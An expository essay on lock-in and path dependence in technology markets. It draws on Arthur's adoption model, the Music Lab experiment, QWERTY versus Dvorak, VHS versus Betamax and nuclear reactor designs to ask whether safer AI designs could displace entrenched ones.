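# Lock-in and selection in the AI market, and whether safer designs can win later

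## Two explanations of why a technology wins

Lock-in occurs when people stay with a product or method because they would lose more by switching than they would gain from a better rival. Economists have argued about it since the 1980s, often using QWERTY keyboards and VHS video recorders as examples. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers are still learning how to make AI systems safe, and a safer design may well arrive after most users have settled on a less safe one. Whether the safer design could still replace the earlier one depends a good deal on why the earlier one leads.

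One explanation is selection, in which the option that better serves the people choosing comes to dominate. If selection decided the outcome, the same technology would win in nearly every rerun of history. The other is contingency, in which the outcome depends on small or accidental early events and a rerun could produce a different winner. Either explanation seems at first to fit ChatGPT's success in the market for consumer assistants, since it was both capable and early.

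The two explanations suggest different strategies for the builders of a safer system. Under selection, they should make the system better for its users, and it will win whenever it arrives. Under contingency, a better system might still lose, while a modest early push, such as a large government order or a default setting on a phone, could settle the market in its favor. Most real cases probably mix the two, so it is more useful to ask how much better a later system has to be to overcome a head start.

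A technology can be "better" in the sense of fit, meaning that it suits the people who choose it, without being safe for anyone else. An AI model that readily helps its user write malicious software is fit in this sense. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models a milder case as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves all of them worse off. Each user of an AI system decides how much of its output to check. Skipping the check often suits the individual, but when most people skip it, the standards of evidence that everyone relies on decline. The argument is theoretical, but it describes how a market could suit each user and still harm users as a group.

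"Leading" is also ambiguous, because one company can have the most users while another earns the most revenue or processes the most tokens. Tokens are the units of text, each a word or part of a word, that suppliers use to measure and price language model use.

### The terms, with a railway as the example

More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. In the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, Puffert traces this gauge to the engineer George Stephenson, who had used it on coal tramways near Newcastle and simply kept it for the new steam railways. Most engineers since then have preferred a broader gauge, but a new line benefits from using the same gauge as the lines it connects to. Railways also replace their track and rolling stock at different times, so new equipment has to fit what is already in use, and the gauge has outlasted all the equipment of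 Stephenson's day.

This is an example of path dependence, the general term for cases where earlier events change which outcomes are likely later. Path dependence does not by itself mean that anything went wrong. Much of the mechanism in Stephenson's case is increasing returns to adoption, meaning that each new adopter makes the technology more attractive to the next. Here the increasing returns came from compatibility. They can also come from learning, because makers improve a product as they sell more of it, and from scale, because unit costs fall. Another source is a network effect, where a product is worth more to each user because other people use it. An AI assistant might have strong increasing returns with hardly any network effect if its maker learns from millions of conversations and no user cares which assistant others use.

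A switching cost is the money, time, data or habit that a user loses by moving to a rival. Switching costs discourage existing users from leaving, while increasing returns influence what newcomers choose. Either can cause lock-in. Both weaken when people multi-home, meaning they use two or more competing products at once, such as a paid AI assistant and the free version of another. Some switching costs also depend on how a supplier releases its product. For example, a company that builds on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can change its hosting supplier without changing the model.

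### Arthur's model of adoption

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, begins with the example of an island where cars arrive all at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. At first the split between left and right is haphazard. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, the remaining drivers choose it too. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and it would be wrong to say later that it won because it was better.

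Arthur turned the island into a model of competing technologies. Economists usually cite the version in Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Page's later commentary, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, reports that it has more than 13,000 citations.

Puffert adapted the numbers in this example from Arthur. Two technologies, A and B, compete for people who arrive one at a time, pick one and keep it. Half of them value A at 10 points and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value for the next arrival. The order of arrival is random, like a series of coin tosses.

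At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B is a random walk, rising or falling by one with equal chance. If B gets 21 adopters ahead, the extra adopters make it worth another 2.1 points, which outweighs the 2-point preference of people who like A. From then on every arrival takes B, and its lead only grows. The same happens in the other direction if A gets 21 ahead. (At a lead of exactly 20, the two options are level for someone who prefers the trailing technology, and that person still follows their own taste.) The walk is certain to reach one of the two limits eventually, and because both are equally far from the start, each technology wins half the time.

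If A becomes 1 point better for everyone, people who like A keep choosing it until B leads by 31, and people who like B start choosing A once A leads by 11. By an old result about gamblers who play until one of them is broke, A's chance of winning is the lead B needs divided by the sum of the leads the two need, or 31/42. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the model in the same way but breaks ties at random, which changes the figures slightly. The average number of arrivals before lock-in is the product of the two leads.

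| A's advantage for everyone | Lead at which B locks in | Lead at which A locks in | Chance that A wins | Average arrivals before lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 21 | 21/42 (50%) | 441 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 16 | 26/42 (62%) | 416 |
| 1 | 31 | 11 | 31/42 (74%) | 341 |
| 2 | 41 | 1 | 41/42 (98%) | 41 |

Above 2 points B has no natural supporters left, and A wins every time. Selection therefore decides the outcome when A's advantage is large compared with how much people's tastes differ, and chance decides it when the advantage is small. A's chance of winning is roughly one half plus its advantage divided by twice the taste gap. The bonus per adopter hardly affects this chance. If each adopter added 0.2 points instead of 0.1, lock-in would come much sooner, but a technology with a 1-point advantage would still win about 73 percent of the time.

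All of this concerns technologies that start level. A safer design that comes late can still win if it is good enough, but the improvement it needs grows with every person who joins the incumbent. Suppose A has won and leads by 100 adopters when B's makers bring out an improved version, and that A's lead is worth 10 points. People who liked B all along will go back to it only if the improvement is worth at least 8 points to them, so below 8 the new B has no chance. A's own supporters will switch only above 12, and at that level B takes every new arrival. At 9 points, B reopens the contest and wins about one time in four. If its makers wait until A leads by 200, the two thresholds rise to 18 and 22.

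Arthur concluded that where adoption has diminishing returns, competing technologies usually divide the market sensibly without government intervention. Hydroelectric power has diminishing returns because builders use the best dam sites first, so further growth costs more and rival sources of power look better. Where returns increase, he concluded, the better technology may lose and ordinary forecasting fails. A small subsidy to the loser then achieves nothing, while a large one may drive the winner out.

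How much of this applies to AI depends on Arthur's simplifying assumptions. In the basic model, the bonus from adoption grows without limit. If it stopped growing after fifteen adopters, neither technology could gain more than 1.5 points from it, so nobody would give up a 2-point preference and both technologies would survive. Arthur's adopters also choose permanently, whereas people can try a new AI assistant at any time. And nobody in the model owns the technologies or sets their prices. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a paper on the economics of language models, describes two possibilities from the earlier literature. High switching costs and self-reinforcing growth could lock the market into early, inferior systems, or rapid progress could keep any leader from becoming entrenched.

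An early start does not by itself lock in a market. The Santa Fe Institute's web page on the economist W. Brian Arthur's work gives Google against AltaVista and Facebook against Myspace as examples of markets with a runaway winner, and in both cases the winner entered later.

### When lock-in counts as a mistake

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence, which help to answer whether anyone did anything wrong when a market settles on the worse technology. Much of the later dispute is about which degree a given case belongs to.

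In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm, because no better option was available. Their example is someone who parts their hair on the left for life because of one whim. In second-degree path dependence, another path would have been better, but nobody could have known that at the time, so the choice is regrettable only in hindsight. Third-degree path dependence is avoidable, because people end up with the worse option even though somebody knew or could have found out that another was better, and there was a workable way to reach it. They consider only this third kind a market failure, and they doubt that it happens often.

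Their reasons are clearest in a second table of Arthur's, in which everyone has the same taste. Technology A is worth 10 points at the start and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B is worth 4 and gains 0.3. The first arrival chooses A, which gives each later arrival more reason to choose it too, so no one adopts B. Yet B would have been worth more than A if each had more than 30 adopters, and with 90 it would have been worth 31 points against 19 for A.

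Liebowitz and Margolis reply that somebody usually owns B and can foresee this. The owner can pay people to start using it. On these numbers the payments are small. The owner pays the first adopter 6 points, each later one slightly less, and nobody after the twentieth, for a total of 63 points. The hundredth adopter then gets 33.7 points from B, compared with 10 from A if nobody else uses it, and the owner can charge for part of the difference. A's owner could bid for early adopters too, but has less to gain. Avoidable lock-in requires somebody who knows enough to choose correctly but doesn't take the profit, and adopters who know almost nothing beyond their own immediate payoff.

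Puffert answers that people lack foresight about a new technology in an untested market. Suppliers and adopters may expect A to stay ahead, and lock-in can happen before anyone knows the true payoffs. On this view, defenders of path dependence were mostly describing regrettable outcomes, while their critics were mostly attacking a claim about avoidable ones. That seems a fair explanation of why the two sides so often failed to address each other's arguments.

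The regrettable kind of lock-in is a safety concern even if nobody made a mistake. If a design's dangers come to light only after wide use, people still need to know whether a replacement can enter the market that late.

The owner's remedy also works less well for safety, because it relies on later adopters paying for what B gives them. If B's main benefit is that it protects strangers, adopters have little reason to pay extra, and the owner may never recover the 63 points. Liebowitz and Margolis count the benefits to all of society when they define an avoidable mistake, but their remedy depends on what adopters will pay. Avoidable lock-in therefore looks likelier for safety than for the qualities Liebowitz and Margolis had in mind, such as the playing time of a video cassette.

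### Eight parallel histories

Nobody can rerun the history of a real market, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts at Columbia University came close with an artificial one called Music Lab. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), they put 48 songs by unknown bands on a website and let 14,341 visitors, mostly young Americans, listen to the songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

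The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of visitors to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. They randomly split the rest equally among eight separate "worlds", where visitors could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads. The researchers used a song's share of downloads in the independent group to measure its quality, meaning its appeal to this audience when visitors couldn't see what others had downloaded.

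Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice between October 2004 and March 2005, with about 7,000 people each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made their popularity much more noticeable.

Each world had only about 700 visitors, who made about 830 downloads in total in the first run. Worlds that small would differ somewhat by chance alone. To allow for this, the researchers randomly split the independent group of about 1,400 in half a thousand times and measured how much market shares differed between the two halves. In both runs, the eight worlds differed from one another by more than the halves did, and they differed more in the second run. The gap between hits and flops was also wider when people could see the download counts, and widest when the list was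 sorted by popularity.

Better songs still did better on average. The best never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank from one world to another, while the best songs varied most in market share, because a good song could be a modest success in one world and a huge hit in the next. This is close to the pattern in Arthur's arithmetic, but it came from real people who were influenced only by a download count.

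In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the experiment with 2,930 mostly older participants and got similar results. A further experiment with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the popularity ranking partway through. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not last across the market as a whole.

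Music Lab is good evidence that early accidents can decide which products get ahead, but much weaker evidence on whether a late arrival can catch up, because all 48 songs started together and listeners had no switching costs. Visitors could download as many songs as they wanted for free and lost nothing by changing their minds, so the experiment isolates imitation. Songs are also very different from AI systems. The researchers expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where there are advertisements and critics and people talk to each other.

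### Habit or taste

Outside such experiments, we can observe only one history, and it is hard to interpret. Salganik and Watts imagine a skeptic arguing with a Harry Potter fan. The skeptic says the books might just as easily have flopped, as the eight publishers who rejected the first one evidently expected. The fan answers that the books succeeded because they were what people wanted. Sales figures cannot settle the argument, because the main evidence that people wanted the books is that they bought them.

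Customer loyalty is similarly hard to explain. Most people who used a product last month use it again this month, and there are two possible causes. One is state dependence, where past use itself raises the chance of future use through habit, saved data or acquired skill. The other is stable taste, where the same people liked the product then and like it now, and their past use has no effect of its own.

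The two explanations can produce the same retention figures, as two imaginary markets show. Each market has two assistants, X and Y. In the taste market, half the people prefer X and half prefer Y, and each person chooses their favorite on 95 percent of days, regardless of what they chose the day before. In the habit market, nobody has a preference, and everyone repeats the previous day's choice 90.5 percent of the time. In both markets, each assistant has half the users and 90.5 percent of people make the same choice as the day before, so no one could tell from a company's published retention figures which market it was in.

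An interruption would distinguish the two markets. If X went offline for a day and everyone had to use Y, the taste market would return to an even split the next day. In the habit market, 90.5 percent of people would still be with Y the next day, 83 percent the day after, and about two thirds on the fifth day. Long records of individual users also help to tell the markets apart. Someone who has used X for weeks and then tries Y once will almost certainly return to X in the taste market, but will probably stay with Y in the habit market.

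So the most informative evidence comes from changes that users did not choose, such as outages, withdrawn products and new default settings. Whether taste or habit explains loyalty matters to anyone who wants to promote a safer system, because a free trial or a temporary rule keeps influencing users after it ends only if the cause is habit. Even then, the effect fades in the example above, and would need increasing returns or some other support to become permanent.

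### Four questions, and two kinds of safer technology

Whether the losing technology was better is often the hardest thing to establish, because the winner has had years of investment that the loser never got. Arthur's example is the steam car, which lost to gasoline in North America after gasoline cars took a decisive lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two models were temporarily superior. Later engineering work suggested that a fully developed steam car might have been preferable, though Arthur warns against trusting such claims too far. A technology that was worse when it lost could still have become better with more development, but only its performance at the time can be measured directly.

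A winning technology may keep its position because of increasing returns, switching costs or habit, or simply because it is better. Any of these can produce the same market share, but they call for different remedies.

The incumbent might be dislodged by a much better product, a rule, a large buyer, or a change in the surrounding technology that makes its lead worthless.

Who bore the harm also matters, because users have a reason to leave a bad design when it harms them. If the harm falls on other people instead, even a market without lock-in may keep the dangerous option, since its users lack that reason to switch.

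The answers depend heavily on the safer technology's form. A rival design, such as an AI system built on different principles from today's language models, has to replace the dominant one. It would start with few or no users and have to overcome the incumbent's whole lead. In the arithmetic above, that required an improvement of 8 to 12 points at a lead of 100 adopters.

Add-on safety is a method that people can apply to the dominant technology without replacing it, such as a filter that screens a chatbot's answers for instructions on making weapons. A company that installs the filter keeps the incumbent's users and the advantages they bring, so the only drawbacks are those of the filter itself. Suppose that slower answers and mistaken refusals make the chatbot half a point less valuable to the company, and that all the benefit goes to strangers. Companies would then have a reason to leave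 the filter off, but a regulator or a major customer could change their decision with a reward or penalty worth slightly more than half a point. Getting them to adopt the rival design would take at least 8 points.

An add-on such as a filter can do only as much as the underlying design allows. If users like the filter, it also makes the incumbent more valuable to them, so a later rival design has to be that much better to replace it.

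## QWERTY keyboards and VHS video recorders

Much of economists' debate about lock-in was about the typewriter keyboard and the home video recorder. In both markets one standard replaced the others, and critics complained that the wrong one had won. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), made the keyboard a famous example of competition leading an industry to settle on an inferior system.

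### How QWERTY became the standard

The Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal arms that carried the letters tended to jam when a typist struck keys quickly, and because the arms hit the paper from underneath, the typist could not see what had gone wrong. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout, whose top row begins with the letters QWERTY. One of their changes put R in that row so that a salesman could quickly peck out the words TYPE WRITER.

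At first, little stopped typewriter makers from abandoning QWERTY. David estimates that the United States had hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Other makers soon built machines without the type arms that jammed, for instance by putting the type on a revolving sleeve, so they had no mechanical need for QWERTY. Two of them, Hammond and Blickensderfer, sold machines with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without type arms began to offer QWERTY as well.

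David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices had. Each new QWERTY machine or QWERTY typist therefore made QWERTY a better choice for the next office or typist. Expectations may have helped too, since a buyer who thinks one keyboard will win has a reason to choose it now.

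Typists could not easily relearn their skill, but manufacturers could cheaply fit any keyboard to the newer machines, so they used the layout typists already knew. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another job.

These forces explain why one keyboard won and stayed dominant, but they would have protected a good keyboard just as well. David relied on a later rival keyboard to show that QWERTY was the wrong one.

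### Whether the Dvorak keyboard was better

August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a new keyboard layout with W. L. Dealey in the 1930s. David noted that its enthusiasts held most of the world's speed-typing records, and that Apple advertised it as 20 to 40 percent faster. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of a typist's return to full-time work.

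Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no support for the view that QWERTY was worse. *Typing Errors* (1996), their version of the argument for Reason magazine, describes their search for the Navy report. Neither the Library of Congress nor the National Archives could produce it, but a copy turned up at an organization called Dvorak International. The report listed no authors, but Earle Strong, a Pennsylvania State University professor who later tested keyboards for the government, reported that Dvorak had run the experiment while serving as a naval officer. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and had already received at least $130,000 for keyboard research.

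In the Navy experiment, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak machines. Their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words per minute, or 75 percent, over 83 hours of practice. Another 18 typists practiced on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent from 29 words per minute. Liebowitz and Margolis could not tell how the Navy had chosen either group, whether the QWERTY typists had comparable ability, or who had trained them. The experimenters also measured the two groups' gains differently. For Dvorak, they compared the first test with the last. For QWERTY, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid any improvement made during the first few days. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. The foreword to the Navy's report also mentions two earlier trials, describing them as unfair tests.

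Strong's own test, commissioned by the General Services Administration and published in 1956, had better controls. Ten government typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days, or more than 100 hours, to regain their old QWERTY speed. Dvorak had reported an average of 52 hours for the Navy typists, according to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a guide on an MIT website. Strong then had the ten continue training while ten QWERTY typists of matching skill got the same amount of extra practice. The QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that the government would never recover the cost of retraining and should instead give its typists more practice on the keyboard they knew.

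Later measurements also found small effects. In 1973, after 104 hours of training on Dvorak, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6 percent faster than they had been on QWERTY. At Oregon State University in 1978, typists reached at most 97.6 percent of their old QWERTY speed after 100 hours of Dvorak training. Neither study gave a comparison group extra QWERTY practice. Liebowitz and Margolis also cite studies of hand and finger movements, which put the difference between the layouts at a few percentage points.

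If typists do no useful work while retraining, then on the Navy's figures of 83 hours of training for a 75 percent gain, they would make up the lost time after roughly 111 hours of typing, or about 14 working days. On Western Electric's figures of 104 hours for a 2.6 percent gain, it would take roughly 4,000 hours, or about two years of typing all day. A trained typist could therefore sensibly stay with QWERTY even if Dvorak were slightly better.

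Strong's test provides little evidence about beginners, who have no old skill to lose. Time magazine reported that children at the University of Chicago's demonstration school learned to type twice as fast on Dvorak. But according to Liebowitz and Margolis, Dvorak's research compared pupils at that school with students at ordinary high schools, who differed in age and ability and took different tests. The evidence is therefore weakest for beginners, the group that matters most for judging the choice made in the 1890s.

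Liebowitz and Margolis also found historical evidence against the popular story that QWERTY won because the only touch typist of the day happened to use it in a famous 1888 contest in Cincinnati. They searched *The New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many such contests, with strong results on several machines. Thomas Osborne typed 142 words per minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different keyboard. QWERTY therefore had real competitors, though a champion's speed is better evidence of the typist's skill than of the layout's quality.

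Their point about computers is weaker. They note that few people switch to Dvorak, even though anyone can now easily change a computer keyboard's layout. But David's theory predicts this too, because people who switch still have to retrain and will find QWERTY on other people's computers.

### David's reply

Liebowitz and Margolis argued in Reason that the Navy's figures implied a return of 2,200 percent a year, and that no large employer would have turned this down. The economist Deirdre McCloskey similarly asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not adopted a better keyboard. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, called this reasoning circular because it assumes that markets correct their failures, which is the point in dispute. David also asked why only those who doubt the market's outcome should have to measure the damage, when nobody had shown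 that the outcome was close to the best possible.

The objection is right that if employers cannot keep the benefit of training, their failure to pay for it is weak evidence about the keyboard. But the charge of circularity does not apply to Strong's experiment, which measured typing directly and did not infer quality from what employers bought.

David also objected to the three degrees of path dependence, under which only an avoidable mistake, the third degree, counts as a market failure. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000), he pointed out that a mistake qualifies only if escaping it would leave everyone better off after paying all the costs of escape. Rational people would already have escaped, so the definition makes such mistakes rare. A bad early choice can still be expensive even when switching is no longer worthwhile, because people spend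 money on patches and workarounds that another path would have spared them. David added that government might be able to fix what private bargaining cannot.

On the evidence, QWERTY is a case of first-degree path dependence and possibly second-degree. Its early association with Remington and touch typing had lasting effects, and a slightly better layout may have existed. But a keyboard designed in the 1930s was not available in the 1890s, and no one has shown that the Ideal keyboard, which was available, was faster. David's argument that QWERTY was an avoidable mistake needed evidence that retraining typists paid for itself in something like ten days, and the Navy experiment is too poor to show that.

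### VHS and Betamax

Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in Japan in the spring of 1975. The Victor Company of Japan (JVC) followed with VHS in October 1976. Both machines drew on an earlier Sony design for schools and businesses, but neither could play the other's tapes. The shares below are of the two formats' combined production and come from *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992).

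| Year | Beta share | VHS share | New recording times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 100% | 0% | Beta 1 hour |
| 1976 | 61% | 39% | VHS 2 hours |
| 1977 | 56% | 44% | Beta 2 hours, VHS 4 hours |
| 1978 | 40% | 60% | Beta 3 hours |
| 1979 | 39% | 61% | Beta 4.5 hours, VHS 6 hours |
| 1984 | 20% | 80% | |
| 1988 | 0.3% | 99.7% | |

Beta's production rose every year until 1984, from 20,000 machines to 6 million, even while its market share fell. VHS won mainly by attracting new buyers and did not need to convert Beta's owners. JVC started a year and a half after Sony, but most eventual customers had not yet bought a recorder. Manufacturers had made only 195,000 Beta machines by the end of 1976, while in 1984 alone they made over 23 million VHS machines.

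Sony's licensing policy made the lead easier to overcome. It had already begun preparing its factory when it invited other companies to adopt its format, so it could no longer change the design cheaply. It refused Hitachi a license in 1975 and was unwilling to build machines for others to sell under their own names. JVC licensed its format, built machines for other companies to sell, and let its partners help improve the design. Hitachi, Sharp, Mitsubishi and JVC's parent company, Matsushita, joined the VHS group, followed by most of the large European brands. Japan's trade ministry, which leaned toward Sony, tried and failed to broker a single standard in 1976. By 1983–84, 40 companies backed VHS and 12 backed Beta.

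The American company RCA was the most valuable partner to win over. In February 1977 it asked Matsushita for a machine that could record for at least three hours, long enough for a football game. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers and had a four-hour version working within two months. After RCA chose VHS, General Electric, Sylvania, Magnavox and Curtis Mathes followed because they thought RCA's format would probably become the American standard.

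Film rental is the best-known network effect in the contest between VHS and Beta, but it came late. In the late 1970s, three quarters of American video recorder owners bought no prerecorded tapes. Sales and rentals began doubling each year only from 1982, when VHS already had 72 percent of production. Rental shops then stocked more VHS films, which gave new buyers another reason to choose VHS. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won eventually even without rental, but that rental kept Beta from surviving as a second format.

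### Chance, alliances or playing time

Arthur wrote in 1990 that VHS and Betamax started at about the same time with similar market shares, until luck and corporate maneuvering tipped the market. But Sony had been selling Betamax for well over a year before VHS went on sale. Cusumano and colleagues accept that an early lead helped a format gain more buyers, but they attribute VHS's lead to deliberate alliances and Matsushita's large factories.

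Liebowitz and Margolis argue that buyers chose VHS because they wanted longer recordings. Sony had chosen a paperback-sized cassette for Beta, while JVC's VHS cassette was larger and held more tape. VHS could therefore record for longer at the same tape speed, and so at similar picture quality. Sony repeatedly caught up, but VHS moved ahead each time, and by the early 1980s Beta offered five hours and VHS eight.

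Evidence on picture quality is mixed. Liebowitz and Margolis cite four reviews in *Consumer Reports*: two favored VHS, one favored Beta and one favored neither. Cusumano and colleagues thought Beta might have been slightly better. An article from the Independent Institute, which published Liebowitz and Margolis's book, accepts that Beta was technically better but says viewers could not see the difference on televisions of the time.

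The effects of the alliances and the playing time are hard to separate, because the longer playing time that buyers wanted also attracted RCA, which could sell it to them. RCA turned Betamax down over its one-hour limit and joined the VHS group after getting four hours. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that VHS won in Japan, the United States and Europe. These were hardly independent tests of whether VHS would win again if history were rerun, because the same manufacturers supplied all three markets and JVC had signed up most European brands early on.

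In *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, Park (2004) simulated alternative histories of the American video recorder market. Sony's countermoves interrupted the rise of VHS only briefly, and the simulations showed no critical mass beyond which a format's success became irreversible. This is evidence against the simplest version of lock-in, in which the first format to get far enough ahead cannot be overtaken.

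The success of VHS therefore looks like first-degree path dependence at most, and perhaps mainly selection. Some people who cared about picture quality may have lost a format they preferred, but there is no good evidence that most buyers would have been better off with Beta.

Sony itself began making VHS recorders in 1988, and stores later replaced their VHS tapes with DVDs. JVC did not get rich from its victory, and a teaching case from NYU Stern attributes this to the open sharing of VHS that had won JVC so many partners. This complicates Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that the owner of a better technology will pay to establish it, because the cheapest way to win adopters may be to give away much of the profit.

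### Evidence that the loser was better

The market shares of QWERTY and VHS don't show whether either was worse than its rivals, so a claim of bad lock-in needs separate evidence about quality.

Experimenters can get around this by making one product worse on purpose. In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lasting lock-in to an inferior product in a laboratory market and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). Their result counts against the idea that bad lock-in is common, although laboratory participants haven't spent years learning to use a product, as typists have.

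The keyboard studies suggest how to compare AI models convincingly. Someone with no stake in either model should run the test, choose the tasks in advance and publish every trial. Users should not know which model they are using, so that reputation cannot affect their judgment. Strong gave the QWERTY group extra practice. Similarly, if the new model's developers spend an extra month tuning it for the test, the incumbent's developers should get the same time and computing power. Otherwise the result may reflect the extra work more than the design.

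A comparison of two designs should give separate results for newcomers and existing users. If a company must spend 60 hours rebuilding its software around a new AI model that then saves it 2 hours a month, it breaks even after 30 months. If its supplier replaces the model every year, it never breaks even. A company with no software to rebuild benefits immediately. The new model could therefore be better for every newcomer even though existing customers have good reason not to switch.

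A safety comparison also has to include harm to people who use neither model. A slow keyboard or a short tape mostly inconveniences its owner, so users' preferences are a reasonable guide to which product is better. A blind test of users' preferences between AI models would miss the harm to outsiders. The testers would also have to send both models the same harmful requests, estimate the damage from the answers, and report the result separately from users' preferences.

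## Water-cooled nuclear reactors and their rivals

A serious reactor accident harms people who never chose the reactor, which makes nuclear power a closer parallel to AI than keyboards or video recorders. Many engineers also believed that a safer reactor design had lost in the market. Most power reactors use ordinary water, which the industry calls light water, to carry heat away and to sustain the nuclear reaction. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argues that light water was inferior to its rivals and won largely because the US Navy had developed it for submarines. By the time other designs were ready for the market, light water was entrenched.

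### What happens when the cooling fails

A reactor splits uranium atoms. Each split releases heat and a few neutrons, which can split more atoms. The neutrons come out too fast to do this efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material made of light atoms that slows them down. They also need a coolant to carry away the heat, which drives a turbine. The moderator and coolant largely determine the type of reactor.

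In a light water reactor, ordinary water is both the moderator, which slows the neutrons, and the coolant. The most common type, the pressurized water reactor, keeps the water under enough pressure to prevent boiling, while a boiling water reactor makes steam directly in the core. Ordinary water is cheap but absorbs some of the neutrons, so these reactors need enriched uranium and a fairly small core. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen that absorbs far fewer neutrons. Canada's CANDU reactors use it as both moderator and coolant and can run on natural uranium, although heavy water is expensive to make. Gas-cooled reactors slow the neutrons with solid graphite and blow carbon dioxide or helium through the core to cool it. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, an essay on the British reactors, explains that gas allows higher temperatures, and so more electricity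 from the same heat, and that the core is less compact.

In a light water reactor accident, stopping the chain reaction is easier than cooling the fuel afterward. The water is also the moderator, so the reaction stops if the water is lost. But radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at about 1.5 percent of full power an hour after shutdown. In a large plant that normally makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 45 megawatts in a small space. Unless water keeps flowing, the fuel can melt, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979. The metal around the fuel can also react with steam to produce hydrogen, which exploded at Fukushima in 2011.

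A CANDU reactor has the same leftover heat, but its moderator sits in a separate tank at low pressure and can absorb some of it. But because the moderator is separate, it stays in place if the coolant boils, and the reaction speeds up slightly, so the design depends on fast shutdown systems. This effect was far stronger in the Soviet RBMK reactor, which combined a graphite moderator with water cooling, and it led to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

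When the gas stops flowing in a gas-cooled reactor, many tons of graphite soak up the heat, so the temperature rises slowly. Modern high-temperature designs also seal the fuel in tiny coated particles that hold in radioactive material even when very hot, and they keep each reactor small enough to lose its leftover heat through its walls. An hour after shutdown, a unit that makes 200 megawatts of heat has only about 3 megawatts to get rid of. However, hot graphite is a hazard because it can react with air or steam.

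### From submarines to power stations

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor program, developed both a pressurized water reactor and a sodium-cooled one. The water-cooled prototype started up in 1953, and the submarine *Nautilus* went to sea with the design in 1955. The sodium-cooled reactor went into the submarine *Seawolf* but proved less reliable, and the Navy chose the water-cooled design. For a submarine, this looks like selection, because the Navy had plenty of enriched uranium, needed a compact engine, and could compare two working machines. A power station's reactor can be much larger, and its owner cares far more about the price of fuel.

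President Eisenhower committed the United States to civilian nuclear power in 1953, and adapting the naval design was the quickest way to deliver it. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge, wanted to do more research first but lost the argument, and the light water plant at Shippingport opened in 1957. Cost estimates gave little reason to prefer any one design. A 1954 comparison that Cowan cites put the cost of electricity at 6.4 mills (0.64 cents) per kilowatt-hour from a boiling water reactor, 6.8 from a pressurized water reactor, 6.5 from a fast breeder (which has no moderator and makes new fuel as it runs), and 10.3 from a sodium-cooled graphite reactor. The engineer who summarized the estimates warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might lie within the margin of uncertainty. Because the designs were so hard to tell apart, early government support could have a large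 effect. By the end of 1960, the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction, and Westinghouse and General Electric had completed or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

The two companies then offered utilities turnkey contracts, which fixed a plant's price before construction and left the builder to pay any unforeseen costs. At Oyster Creek in 1963, General Electric promised power at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60 percent below the Atomic Energy Commission's figure from the year before. US utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the owner of a better technology would pay early adopters to use it. Westinghouse and General Electric did much the same for light water, but they could do so because of their size and naval experience, which are not much evidence that theirs was the best reactor for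 a power station.

In 1968 the largest light water reactor that had operated for at least a year produced 200 megawatts of electricity, while the average reactor on order that year was 926 megawatts. Utilities relied on manufacturers' claims that bigger plants would be much cheaper, which turned out to be far from true.

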